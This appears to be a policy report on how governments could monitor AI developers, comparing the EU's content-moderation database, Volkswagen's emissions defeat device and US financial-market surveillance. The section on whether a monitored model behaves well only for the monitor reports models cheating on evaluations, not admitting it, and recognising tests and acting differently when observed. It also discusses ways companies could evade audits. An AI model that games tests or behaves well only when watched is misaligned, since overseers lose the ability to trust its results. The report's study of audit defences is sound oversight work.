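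Even a simple count of users can be wrong. An AI feed might include usage totals, much like the monthly user numbers that the European Commission requires most platforms to publish every six months. YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google blamed unclear instructions and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, although the figure counted signed-in users.

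YouTube's report also illustrates the base-rate problem. It put the accuracy of its filters for users' content at 98.9 percent but said they caught only 0.15 percent of what they should have. Both figures can be right, because most content is innocent and a filter that flags almost nothing will be correct about nearly all of it. An AI developer could report a similarly high accuracy for a filter that missed nearly every dangerous conversation, so a regulator should ask for the share of dangerous conversations caught and the number of false alarms.

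Vague records limit what anyone can learn from the feed. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion records from the months around the June 2024 European Parliament elections to see whether the elections had changed how platforms moderated. They found almost no sign of a change, but couldn't tell whether platforms had moderated as usual or the records were too vague to show a difference. On average, platforms put 41 percent of their decisions in one catch-all category, barely less than in the database's early months, and four platforms left every optional field empty.

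Some records were plainly wrong. On one day in May 2024, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 records stating that it had moderated content before the content was published, about 0.1 percent of its records that day. X stated that people made 99 percent of its decisions but also reported no delay in making them. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) adds that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automatic moderation in their own reports but marked none of their database entries as fully automatic.

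The feed was informative when a platform filled in its records precisely. In September 2024, LinkedIn's records showed a sharp rise in deleted comments that LinkedIn had labelled as election misinformation. The dates showed that people had posted the comments in mid-July, about 45 days before LinkedIn acted. Tessa and colleagues could see from these few fields what LinkedIn had removed and how late it was, without reading the comments.

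Regulatory pressure has improved the data only slowly. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over transparency, but X's records had not improved by late 2024. The Commission imposed common templates for platforms' reports from July 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues still found many of the old problems.

The European feed shows that a regulator can collect millions of standard records a day from hundreds of companies, but also that the records need checking. Researchers found the faults mainly by comparing the records with a second set of figures. For an AI feed, customers' bills could be used to check reported token use. No such second source exists for a count of dangerous requests, so a regulator would need to inspect a sample of the developer's own records, or send test requests that should trigger the filters and check whether they appear in the feed.

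Outsiders helped find the faults in the European data because it is public, although the European Commission's *Research API* returns at most 1,000 rows per query. A government could also publish AI usage totals, but not flagged conversations, so fewer people could check the most sensitive feeds for mistakes.

### What a feed would miss

No feed would cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Ansari sees regulating the chips that run these models as the remaining option. One participant in the American workshops described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If a feed made the large services less attractive to criminals, some would probably switch to open-weight models. Officials might then mistake the resulting fall in alerts for a fall in crime.

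Foreign hosts cause a similar problem. Someone in Britain can send requests to a company abroad that has no British office and no reason to obey a British regulator. Some networks, such as Petals, split a request among computers that belong to different people, possibly in several countries, so there may be no host with the whole record. A government could ask its allies to share their feeds, but that wouldn't help if a host's government wanted to conceal how people used the host.

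Even domestic hosts lack some records, since OpenAI and Amazon store no text in some cases. On Google's cloud, customers can log requests to another developer's model only if they use a regional endpoint, and the log goes into the customer's own database. In these cases, a feed could still include usage totals, because companies need token counts for billing. It could include flagged conversations only if a filter examined the text in transit and the host could keep what the filter caught. Customers who have paid for confidentiality, such as hospitals and law firms, would object to that.

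A developer's internal use of its models is technically the easiest of these gaps to close, because the company runs the models and can keep every record, so the obstacle is mainly legal. Kwon and Casper found that the EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it builds and uses solely for scientific research. A developer could argue that a model that automates AI research qualifies for this exemption. California requires summaries of internal risks, but they don't have to include the underlying data. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would let officials demand a developer's code, data and models, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

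Internal models also change more often than public ones. Because an internal model has no customers to warn, a company can keep retraining it and connecting it to new tools without announcing a release. A feed that reported only new versions could miss many of these changes, so records of what the models did would be more useful.

A feed from OpenAI's public products would have contained little of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face attack. Records of tool use from inside the company might have shown the early warning signs in May, but OpenAI's staff saw those signs and didn't stop the agents. Officials would have had to find the activity among the routine actions of many other agents, understand that it mattered and persuade OpenAI to act.

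## Can a monitored model or company behave well only for the monitor?

A government that tests models and collects developers' records gives those developers a reason to look good to officials. A company could treat the government's requests specially, tune its model to the measures officials track, or report only flattering results. The model could also recognise a test and behave differently, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Researchers have good evidence that models recognise tests and that AI companies have picked flattering results to publish. No public evidence shows an AI developer giving a government special answers, but a carmaker once did something very similar.

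### How Volkswagen's cars passed their tests

Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software could distinguish an official emissions test from ordinary driving. In the test, a car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On the rollers, the wheels turned while the steering wheel hardly moved, which rarely happens on a road. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

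The people who exposed this weren't looking for fraud. John German, of the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, expected American diesels to be fairly clean because American limits were stricter than European ones, and he hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. The council commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable measuring equipment. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory, but in the 2014 road results one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

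Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but they still exceeded the limit when California's regulator retested them. The company admitted what it had done only after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

Regulators then changed the tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency said it would add tests that it would not describe to carmakers beforehand. In 2016 the European Commission made road tests with portable equipment a compulsory part of approving new cars, although at first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road and still pass.

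Outsiders caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests because they could attach a meter to an exhaust pipe without the company's help. They cannot test a closed AI model this independently, because every request goes through computers that the developer or another host controls.

### Special treatment for the government's requests

A developer's servers record which account sent each request, so the company could give a known government account a safer model or stricter filters. Officials often identify themselves to the company. AI institutes use privileged connections that developers set up for them, and Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators usually have to notify a company before they audit it.

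*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the possibility that a company advertises one model and serves another, by accident or on purpose. Researchers have found such mismatches at hosts of Llama models, but these affected ordinary customers, and nobody has shown that a host chose its model according to who was asking. Small substitutions are the hardest to find. *API-TAIL* points out that a host that swaps the model on only a few requests saves money and leaves most answers unchanged.

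Social media offers a closer parallel. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) cites research from the 2024 European Parliament elections that found significant differences between what TikTok's official API returned and what its users saw. The differences don't prove that TikTok meant to mislead anyone, but a regulator with only the official API would not have noticed them.

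### Tuning to the measure and choosing what to publish

In Japan, officials judged Meta's fight against scams partly by searching its public library of advertisements. Reuters reported from internal documents (Carrier Management, 2025) that Meta's staff worked out which search terms Japanese users favoured, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Soon the searches turned up almost no scams, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. A Meta spokesman denied that this was misleading, saying that the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms. The deletions did protect users, but officials could no longer use the searches to judge how common scams were among advertisements that nobody had searched for.

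A developer that knew a government's safety questions could do the same by training its model on them. AI companies already compete on public measures such as Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking that asks people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions there before it launched Llama 4, and that a few favoured companies could test many versions and publish only the best score. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the score by about 50 points, which on the Arena's scale is equivalent to winning 57 percent of comparisons against an otherwise equal model.

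Some of that gain can be pure luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two scores is *r*. The best of them will then beat the average by about

2σ × √(1 − r).

The version that scores highest by luck gains two standard deviations if the versions' scores are unrelated, but only one if their correlation is 0.75, which is plausible for versions of one model. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) explains that outsiders can't simply subtract this advantage because they see only one score and don't know how many versions the company tried or how similar they were.

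Selective publication is hard to challenge because every published figure can be true. The gaps in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack and in LinkedIn's records for the EU show how much an official can miss, though they don't prove that either company meant to hide anything. Financial regulators have similar trouble with the trading data that firms send them.

### Models that cheat in tests

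A model can also earn a misleading score without help from its developer. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how the American centre searched the records of its past tests for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what testers want to measure and how they built the task. Some models looked up published answers, and others satisfied the automatic marker without doing the intended work.

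CAISI found successful cheating in about 0.3 percent of the records from each of two public benchmarks, and in 4.8 percent of those from its own version of a hacking benchmark. The search may have missed cases, so these are minimum figures. Attempts were much more common than successes, according to CAISI's full write-up. The models in these records date from 2025 or earlier. According to CyberScoop, AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for this behaviour had tried to cheat on hacking tasks, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

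Testers can reduce the problem by closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly and reading the transcripts. A government that receives only a final score from a developer can't read the transcripts.

### Models that recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than their predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese developers' models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within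 months.

A score of 0.89 is still far from perfect, which matters when tests are rare. Suppose the best model's ratings form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use. To recognise two-thirds of the tests, the model would have to mistake about a tenth of real requests for tests. If it mistook only one real request in a thousand, it would miss about 91 percent of the tests. A model that behaved better whenever it classified a request as a test would therefore also behave better with many real users. This benefit will shrink as recognition improves. The study's real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's actual traffic.

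The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked to, but not whether they act on it, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A government's test could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is.

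In another experiment, a model behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the effect people usually fear. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that called the task a benchmark cut cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

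In 43 percent of the transcripts from an audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether treating the situation as a test made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess whether another model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

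For a monitoring office, the worst effect may be on trends. If a model recognises a share *s* of the questions and behaves perfectly on those, the office will measure

measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − s).

A new version that recognised half the questions would appear to cut failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, even if nothing had improved for users. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

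### What questions alone can prove

A company may answer an auditor differently from its customers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2023) prove that if the auditor can only send questions through an interface the company runs for audits, answers that pass the audit can't show whether customers get the same ones, however many questions the auditor asks.

A second source that the company doesn't control does help, even if the two sources never match perfectly. Suppose the auditor's method of matching them is right a share *p* of the time, and the company has altered a share γ of its answers. The share of mismatches will be

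γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p).

If a method is right 94.2 percent of the time, an honest company will produce mismatches 5.8 percent of the time, and a company that alters a tenth of its answers will produce them 14.6 percent of the time. In an experiment with census data, 127 cross-checks among 750 questions gave a 70 percent chance of detecting manipulation. The auditor has to estimate the method's accuracy without the company's help, because a company that influenced the estimate could pass off its alterations as ordinary noise.

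It also helps an auditor to know beforehand what good answers look like, but only if the auditor keeps that knowledge private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) prove that a company can always choose a set of answers that is both plausible and compliant if it knows which answers the auditor will find plausible.

A company might also behave honestly during the audit and change its model later. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume that the company must keep giving the same answers to questions already asked but may change all the others. If its models can fit any set of answers, the auditor can get no better guarantee by choosing questions strategically than by picking them at random. They conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send questions.

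The auditor can also hide which questions count. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the company answers a large set of questions and cryptography lets the auditor read some of the answers without revealing which. In the paper's example, the auditor compares how often a system says yes to two groups. With 200 questions about each group, a company that exceeds the permitted gap between the two rates by one percentage point can pass by altering 2 of the 400 answers. If the 400 are hidden among 2,000, the paper's formula implies that the company would need to alter 220 answers to have a 95 percent chance of passing.

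More alterations are easier to catch. The auditor can plant *k* check questions whose true answers it already knows. If the company fails to spot each one with probability *q*, the chance of catching an alteration is

1 − (1 − q × share of answers altered)ᵏ.

The table assumes that *q* is 0.8.

| | 400 known questions | 400 hidden among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the company alters | 2 | 220 |
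| Chance of detection with 5 check questions | 2% | 37% |
| Chance of detection with 50 check questions | 18% | 99% |

A company willing to take more risk could alter fewer than 220. When Godinot and colleagues (2026) applied their formulas to real datasets, hiding the questions often only about doubled the chance of detection. All four papers also study yes-or-no decisions and fairness between groups. A chatbot's free text varies between replies, so an alteration is harder to define, let alone prove.

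### Making deception harder

A government office could test a closed model by anonymously buying an ordinary account and asking the same questions that it sends through its official connection. If the official answers were consistently safer, even after allowing for legitimate differences in filters and settings, the office would have reason to suspect special treatment. But developers ban accounts that ask too many dangerous questions, so the anonymous accounts may not last. The office also can't anonymously test a version without safeguards, because developers give such versions only to testers they know.

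Test questions that resemble real traffic are harder for both the company and the model to recognize. One method starts from real conversations and has the tested model rewrite the latest replies. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the original conversation affected the results even after they replaced the last nine messages. Conversations from the tested model's own family work better, but the office would have to get them from the developer or users, and they contain private information.

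With deeper access, evaluators can look directly for signs that a model has recognised a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, describes reading a model's reasoning as a primary method, but expects more capable models to be better at concealing what they have recognised. Developers also decide who may read that reasoning. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at AISI, had access to the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also suppress the internal signals of test recognition. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which safety-related behaviour changed when researchers did this.

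Secret questions that change regularly are the best defence against tuning. If a model does much better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, the developer has probably tuned it to the old questions, or those questions have leaked into its training data. The American centre used an unpublished software test in this way, and GLM-5.2 fell short of Z.ai's own results. But a developer's servers receive every question the office asks, so a question is fully secret only until its first use.

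Test requests that the office sends to check a live data feed can also reveal selective reporting. If the feed leaves out 5 percent of records at random, 60 such requests give a 95 percent chance that at least one will be missing. A company that leaves out only embarrassing records is harder to catch, because the office must first provoke an embarrassing answer. If the office asks about a particular missing record, the company also learns which account belongs to the government. Business customers' logs would be another check, but no customer has logs of a model that the developer uses only internally.

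Developers could also sign a record of which model version answered each request. A signed record could still be false, but the company couldn't change its account later, and the false record would be useful evidence in court. Certificates from the chip would prove more, but they are years away and would require the government to trust the chip's manufacturer.

None of these checks will deter a company that loses little when it is caught. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, and the company complied, according to Carrier Management. Penalties under the AI laws are much milder. Illinois caps them at $3 million for repeat violations, so a company with a one-in-ten chance of being caught would pay at most $300,000 on average.

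Whistleblower protection matters because employees may know about a deception that no outside test can find. But employees cannot report what nobody at the company has noticed, such as a model having learned to recognise tests.

### Secret questions and public results

Keeping the questions secret prevents companies from tuning their models to them, but it also makes the office harder to criticise. A company can't easily contest a bad result, the public can't tell whether officials chose questions that would favour one developer or punish another, and outside researchers can't point out badly written questions.

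An office could keep its current questions secret and publish almost everything else, including the behaviours it tracks, the number of questions, its methods and its error rates. It could release most questions when it retires them. To show that it hadn't swapped questions after seeing the answers, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list before testing, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. The fingerprint wouldn't show that the questions were fair, so a court or an independent auditor might need to inspect the current list.

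Some questions, such as detailed ones about biological weapons, would be too dangerous to publish even after the office stopped using them. The office would have to show others to developers early, because a developer can't properly fix a dangerous answer without seeing the question that produced it. The office would then need to write replacements, so keeping the questions secret would take ongoing work.

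A monitor can publish failure rates without revealing the test questions. When the American centre paused its public reports in 2026, outsiders lost access to the results as well.

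## What has continuous surveillance of financial markets achieved?

Stock-market regulators already run the kind of compulsory data feed that some people want for AI. American exchanges and brokers must report almost every order for shares and options, whether or not it leads to a trade. Regulators can now follow one order across many markets, which used to take a lot of manual work. But the system took twelve years to finish and has cost several times the original estimate, and regulators have not published how many cases began with its data.

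### The crash that regulators struggled to explain

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and quickly regained most of the loss. Two agencies investigated this "flash crash": the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. They took until 30 September to publish their explanation. They concluded that the crash began when one investment firm's software sold about $4.1 billion of futures on a share index into a volatile market.

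The delay was partly due to scattered and incomplete records. According to FINRA (2026), the private body that supervises American brokers, its own audit trail didn't include orders or trades on exchanges, so it collected those from each exchange under a separate agreement and converted them into a common format. Officials could also request records from brokers through another system, the "electronic blue sheets", but these covered only completed trades. They therefore couldn't show spoofing, in which a trader creates a false impression of demand by placing orders they intend to cancel.

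The SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, according to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The audit trail would help people understand a crash after it happened. By mid-June, the SEC had already approved a measure that could stop a fall while it was happening, an automatic pause in trading for any large company's shares that moved too far in five minutes.

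CAT also has a gap because it covers shares and options but not futures, where the flash crash began. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing in the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty, though experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. Officials had not mentioned him in their 2010 explanation of the crash, and a whistleblower's tip helped investigators find him.

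### What the audit trail contains

Each CAT record describes one event in the life of an order, with details such as the share, price, quantity and time. For example, a customer asks a broker to buy 500 shares, the broker sends the order to an exchange, the exchange receives it, and someone fills, changes or cancels it. Each step produces its own record. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), each firm gives the order its own identifier, and a central database joins the records by linking these identifiers in a chain and assigning one number to the whole chain.

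Firms have until 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day to report. Under the plan the SEC approved in 2016, regulators then waited until the fifth day for fully corrected and linked records. The reporting is continuous in that it happens every trading day, but it was not designed to let officials watch a crime in progress.

CAT's planners expected about 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or roughly 611 billion per trading day. Most of these were offers, changes and cancellations, since Americans made only about 112 million share trades a day even in the record year of 2025. Much of the growth came from software that constantly updates option prices. The SEC calculated that typical daily option quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

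Costs also rose. The SEC estimated $55.8 million a year in 2016, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that costs had "ballooned beyond belief". The volume of data explains much of the increase. The 2016 estimate works out to about $3.80 per million expected records, and the 2025 budget to about $1.60 per million events recorded in 2024. This rough comparison suggests that each record cost less than planned, but there were far more of them.

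CAT's budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million after the SEC relaxed some requirements. In March 2026 the SEC approved further cuts, which Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* puts at $55 million to $73 million a year. The cuts shorten how long CAT keeps data and reduce functions that regulators seldom use, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

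### Twelve years to build and no settled way to pay

The SEC adopted the rule requiring CAT on 18 July 2012, and the exchanges reported that they had finished on 15 July 2024. Part of the delay came from having competing exchanges build the system together. The exchanges and FINRA have one vote each. In mid-2026, key decisions needed 19 of the 28 votes, and four groups of commonly owned exchanges together held 21. FINRA complains that two groups could block a decision, while it had only one vote despite overseeing the more than 40 percent of share trading that happens off exchanges. FINRA is an interested party, but the SEC also notes in its review that a group's votes need not match its share of trading or of the costs.

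The SEC's 2023 funding plan let the exchanges and FINRA pass all of their costs on to brokers, who have no vote. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, struck the plan down. National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025) gives two reasons: the SEC had not justified making brokers pay for something that others controlled, and it had relied on an outdated cost analysis. The court delayed the effect of its ruling for 60 days and left the system itself in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

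In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement funding plan. For each trade, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange (or FINRA) each pay a third, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, and the trading firm Citadel Securities promptly challenged this plan as well. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supports their challenge. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all. FINRA observed in June 2026 that CAT still had no permanent funding eleven years after the first funding proposal.

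On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over running CAT. It would repeal the 2012 rule and have exchanges and brokers report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor, and Congress would fund the system. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the American Securities Association welcomed the plan. *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) reports that several large users and payers, including FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and the brokers' main trade group, had already supported funding through Congress. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the existing arrangement continues in the meantime.

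### How the customers' names came out

The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in the database. In 2020 the SEC dropped the requirement for social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it also dropped the requirement for the names, addresses and birth years of individual Americans. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the customer information already in CAT.

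Regulators can still use a code in CAT to follow one customer across several brokers. To learn whose code it is, they must ask a broker, usually through the old blue-sheet system. Officials can therefore spot a suspicious pattern in CAT and identify the person only when they have a reason to look further.

Critics thought even this left too much at risk. In July 2026, while the SEC's inspector general was investigating a leak of case files, the American Securities Association called for removing ordinary investors' identifiers from CAT (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). The leak showed that a regulator can lose control of sensitive records, but it wasn't evidence of a break-in at CAT, because the files came from the SEC's casework.

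### Buying data instead of demanding it

The SEC built a much simpler system while the exchanges were still planning CAT. The Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS) began operating in January 2013, less than three years after the flash crash. It takes in the feeds that exchanges already sell to trading firms, along with the combined public feeds of prices and trades. Because these feeds already existed, the SEC didn't have to make thousands of brokers change their software. In its early years, MIDAS collected about a billion records a day.

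MIDAS shows what happened on the exchanges but not who placed the orders. Officials can't use it to trace an order from the customer through several brokers, or to tell whether orders on two exchanges came from the same person. A government that probes AI models through purchased accounts faces a similar tradeoff. It can start quickly, but it sees only what the seller offers to customers.

Britain made reporting mandatory but required less than the United States did. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires investment firms to report each completed trade by the end of the next working day. The standard form has 65 fields, including who bought, who sold, and which person or algorithm made the decision.

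| System | How regulators get the data | What it covers | Are customers identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | Exchanges and brokers report every trading day | Every stage of an order | By code; brokers supply names on request |
| MIDAS | The SEC takes commercial and public feeds | Orders and trades shown on exchanges | No |
| Electronic blue sheets | Brokers answer individual requests | Completed trades | Yes, by name and tax number |
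| British transaction reports | Firms report by the next working day | Completed trades | Yes |

The British reports can reveal insider trading, since that requires a completed trade and an identifiable buyer or seller. They are less useful against spoofing, which relies on orders that the trader cancels. To detect spoofing, Britain relies partly on firms and exchanges to watch orders and report suspicious ones. An AI regulator would similarly have to choose whether to record only what a model finally did or also the attempts that a filter stopped.

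### Errors that lasted for years

Compulsory reports can contain errors for years before they are corrected. In March 2019 the FCA fined UBS £27.6 million and Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million for faulty transaction reports. Both banks' errors began in November 2007, when the reporting rules took effect, and continued into 2017. The banks left out details or entire trades, and also reported trades they didn't need to. During those years the FCA was using the reports to look for market abuse.

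CAT has had the same problem on a larger scale. Citadel Securities reported about 42.2 billion order events inaccurately, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities to Pay $1M Over CAT Reporting Failures* (2024). Three of the 33 types of error accounted for 41.8 billion of those events, or 99 percent. After fixing these problems, the firm found four more, which had affected another 3.2 billion events between December 2021 and June 2024. GRC Report's *FINRA Fines Citadel Securities and IMC Financial Markets for CAT Reporting Violations* says that another trading firm, IMC, misreported about 21.8 billion events over three years.

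These firms don't seem to have been hiding anything. According to FX News Group's *Citadel Securities to pay $1M fine for alleged FINRA rule violations* (2024), Citadel's errors came from faulty code, bad data from other companies and its own reading of unclear reporting rules, and it found many of them itself. An honest company can corrupt a feed as thoroughly as a dishonest one because software repeats a single mistake billions of times. Citadel's fine came to about two cents for every thousand records it got wrong, which gave firms little reason to fix errors quickly.

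Errors are much easier to find when two firms report the same event. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, for example, CAT can flag it if their records don't match. But some facts are known to only one firm. American brokers must mark whether a customer is selling shares they own or selling "short", which usually means selling borrowed shares. FX News Group's *SEC charges Citadel Securities for violating provision of Regulation SHO* reports that a coding error caused Citadel Securities to mismark what were estimated to be millions of orders over five years. The SEC found that the firm had passed the inaccurate data on to regulators. The records looked normal, and the other side of the trade had no record to compare them with. A developer's count of flagged conversations would be just as hard to check.

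### Data that nobody could use, and a number that banks made up

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required companies to report swaps, private contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. New databases called swap data repositories began collecting the reports at the end of 2012. In March 2013, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia said publicly that the agency's staff could not find the "London Whale" in the data, a JPMorgan trader whose enormous positions had recently lost the bank more than $6 billion.

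O'Malia blamed the CFTC's own rules, which specified what companies had to report but not the format, so each company used its own terms and codes. Even accurate records from two banks could be impossible to combine, and some files were so large that the agency's software crashed when staff tried to open them. The repositories had enough data from the beginning, but officials couldn't search it for what they most needed to see. The CFTC spent years tightening its rules, and the main revised standards didn't take effect until December 2022.

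Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, had a more basic flaw. For most of its existence it was based on banks' own estimates of what they would pay to borrow, even though it set the interest on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a panel of banks submitted estimates, and an administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest.

This kept one absurd submission from distorting the rate, but a bank could still move the rate for its own benefit. Suppose 16 banks submit 1.01 percent, 1.02 percent and so on up to 1.16 percent. The middle eight run from 1.05 to 1.12, and their average is 1.085 percent. If the bank at 1.12 submits 0.90 instead, the administrator discards that figure, but the middle eight now run from 1.04 to 1.11 and the average falls to 1.075. On contracts worth $100 billion, that drop of 0.01 percentage points is worth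 $2.5 million over three months.

Traders at several banks asked colleagues to submit Libor figures that would help their positions. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low figures so that they wouldn't look weak. Barclays was the first to settle, in June 2012, and fines across the industry came to billions of dollars. Regulators then phased Libor out in favour of rates calculated from actual loans. In the United States, the main replacement uses overnight loans secured by government bonds.

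Proving that a bank had lied was hard, because its submission was an opinion. In 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders, ruling that prosecutors had not shown the submitted rates to be false. A developer's estimate of how often its model helps criminals would have the same weakness, and averaging several developers' estimates wouldn't fix it. An inspector could at least check a count taken from logs by a method that every developer had to follow.

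### Has the surveillance caught anyone?

Continuous surveillance of financial markets has helped regulators detect suspected misconduct, but the public evidence consists mainly of individual cases. In December 2022 the SEC charged two men over an alleged $47 million scheme. It alleged that one, who worked for a large asset manager, tipped off the other, who bought or sold shares just before the manager's big orders moved the price. The SEC said its staff uncovered the pattern using the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database. The database was well suited to detecting this scheme, which was visible only by comparing the timing of two parties' orders over many trades.

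Other kinds of trading data have also led to cases. In July 2022 the SEC charged nine people in three alleged insider-trading schemes that together made more than $6.8 million. All three investigations began with the SEC's own data analysts, who look for people whose trades are improbably well timed.

FINRA told the SEC that CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened" the detection of fraud, insider trading and manipulation, but gave no figures. It says it uses the data to look for spoofing, to check whether brokers got their customers a fair price, and to decide which firms to examine, which also reduces how much data it has to request from them. These benefits are plausible, and FINRA is well placed to know about them, but it isn't a neutral judge because it uses CAT every day and one of its subsidiaries operates the system.

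Neither the SEC nor FINRA has published how many cases began with CAT and how many began with a tip, older data or a firm's own report. Even a full count would omit the misconduct that surveillance deterred and include some cases that the older systems would have caught anyway. In April 2026, almost two years after the exchanges finished building CAT, the SEC was still asking the public whether it was necessary and whether other sources would be enough.

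### How far the comparison with AI holds

Market data is much easier to monitor than conversations with AI because an order consists mostly of numbers and codes. Software can search for someone who repeatedly places large orders on one side of the market, trades on the other and then cancels the large orders. Some AI records are similar, such as the model version, the token count and whether an agent opened a website or ran a program. But the text of a conversation is free-form, and no standard field can record why someone asked a question. The market precedent therefore supports a feed of AI usage records much better than it supports a feed of full conversations.

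Financial regulators also knew what they were looking for. Insider trading and manipulation were illegal long before CAT, so an official who found a suspicious pattern could start a case. Many of the harms that people hope AI monitoring will find, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, break no specific law. However, regulators don't need to define every offense before they start monitoring. Congress did not explicitly ban spoofing in futures markets until July 2010, and regulators worked out much of the ban's meaning by bringing cases. An AI regulator could begin with acts that are already crimes, such as fraud and hacking, and use what it learns to define other offenses.

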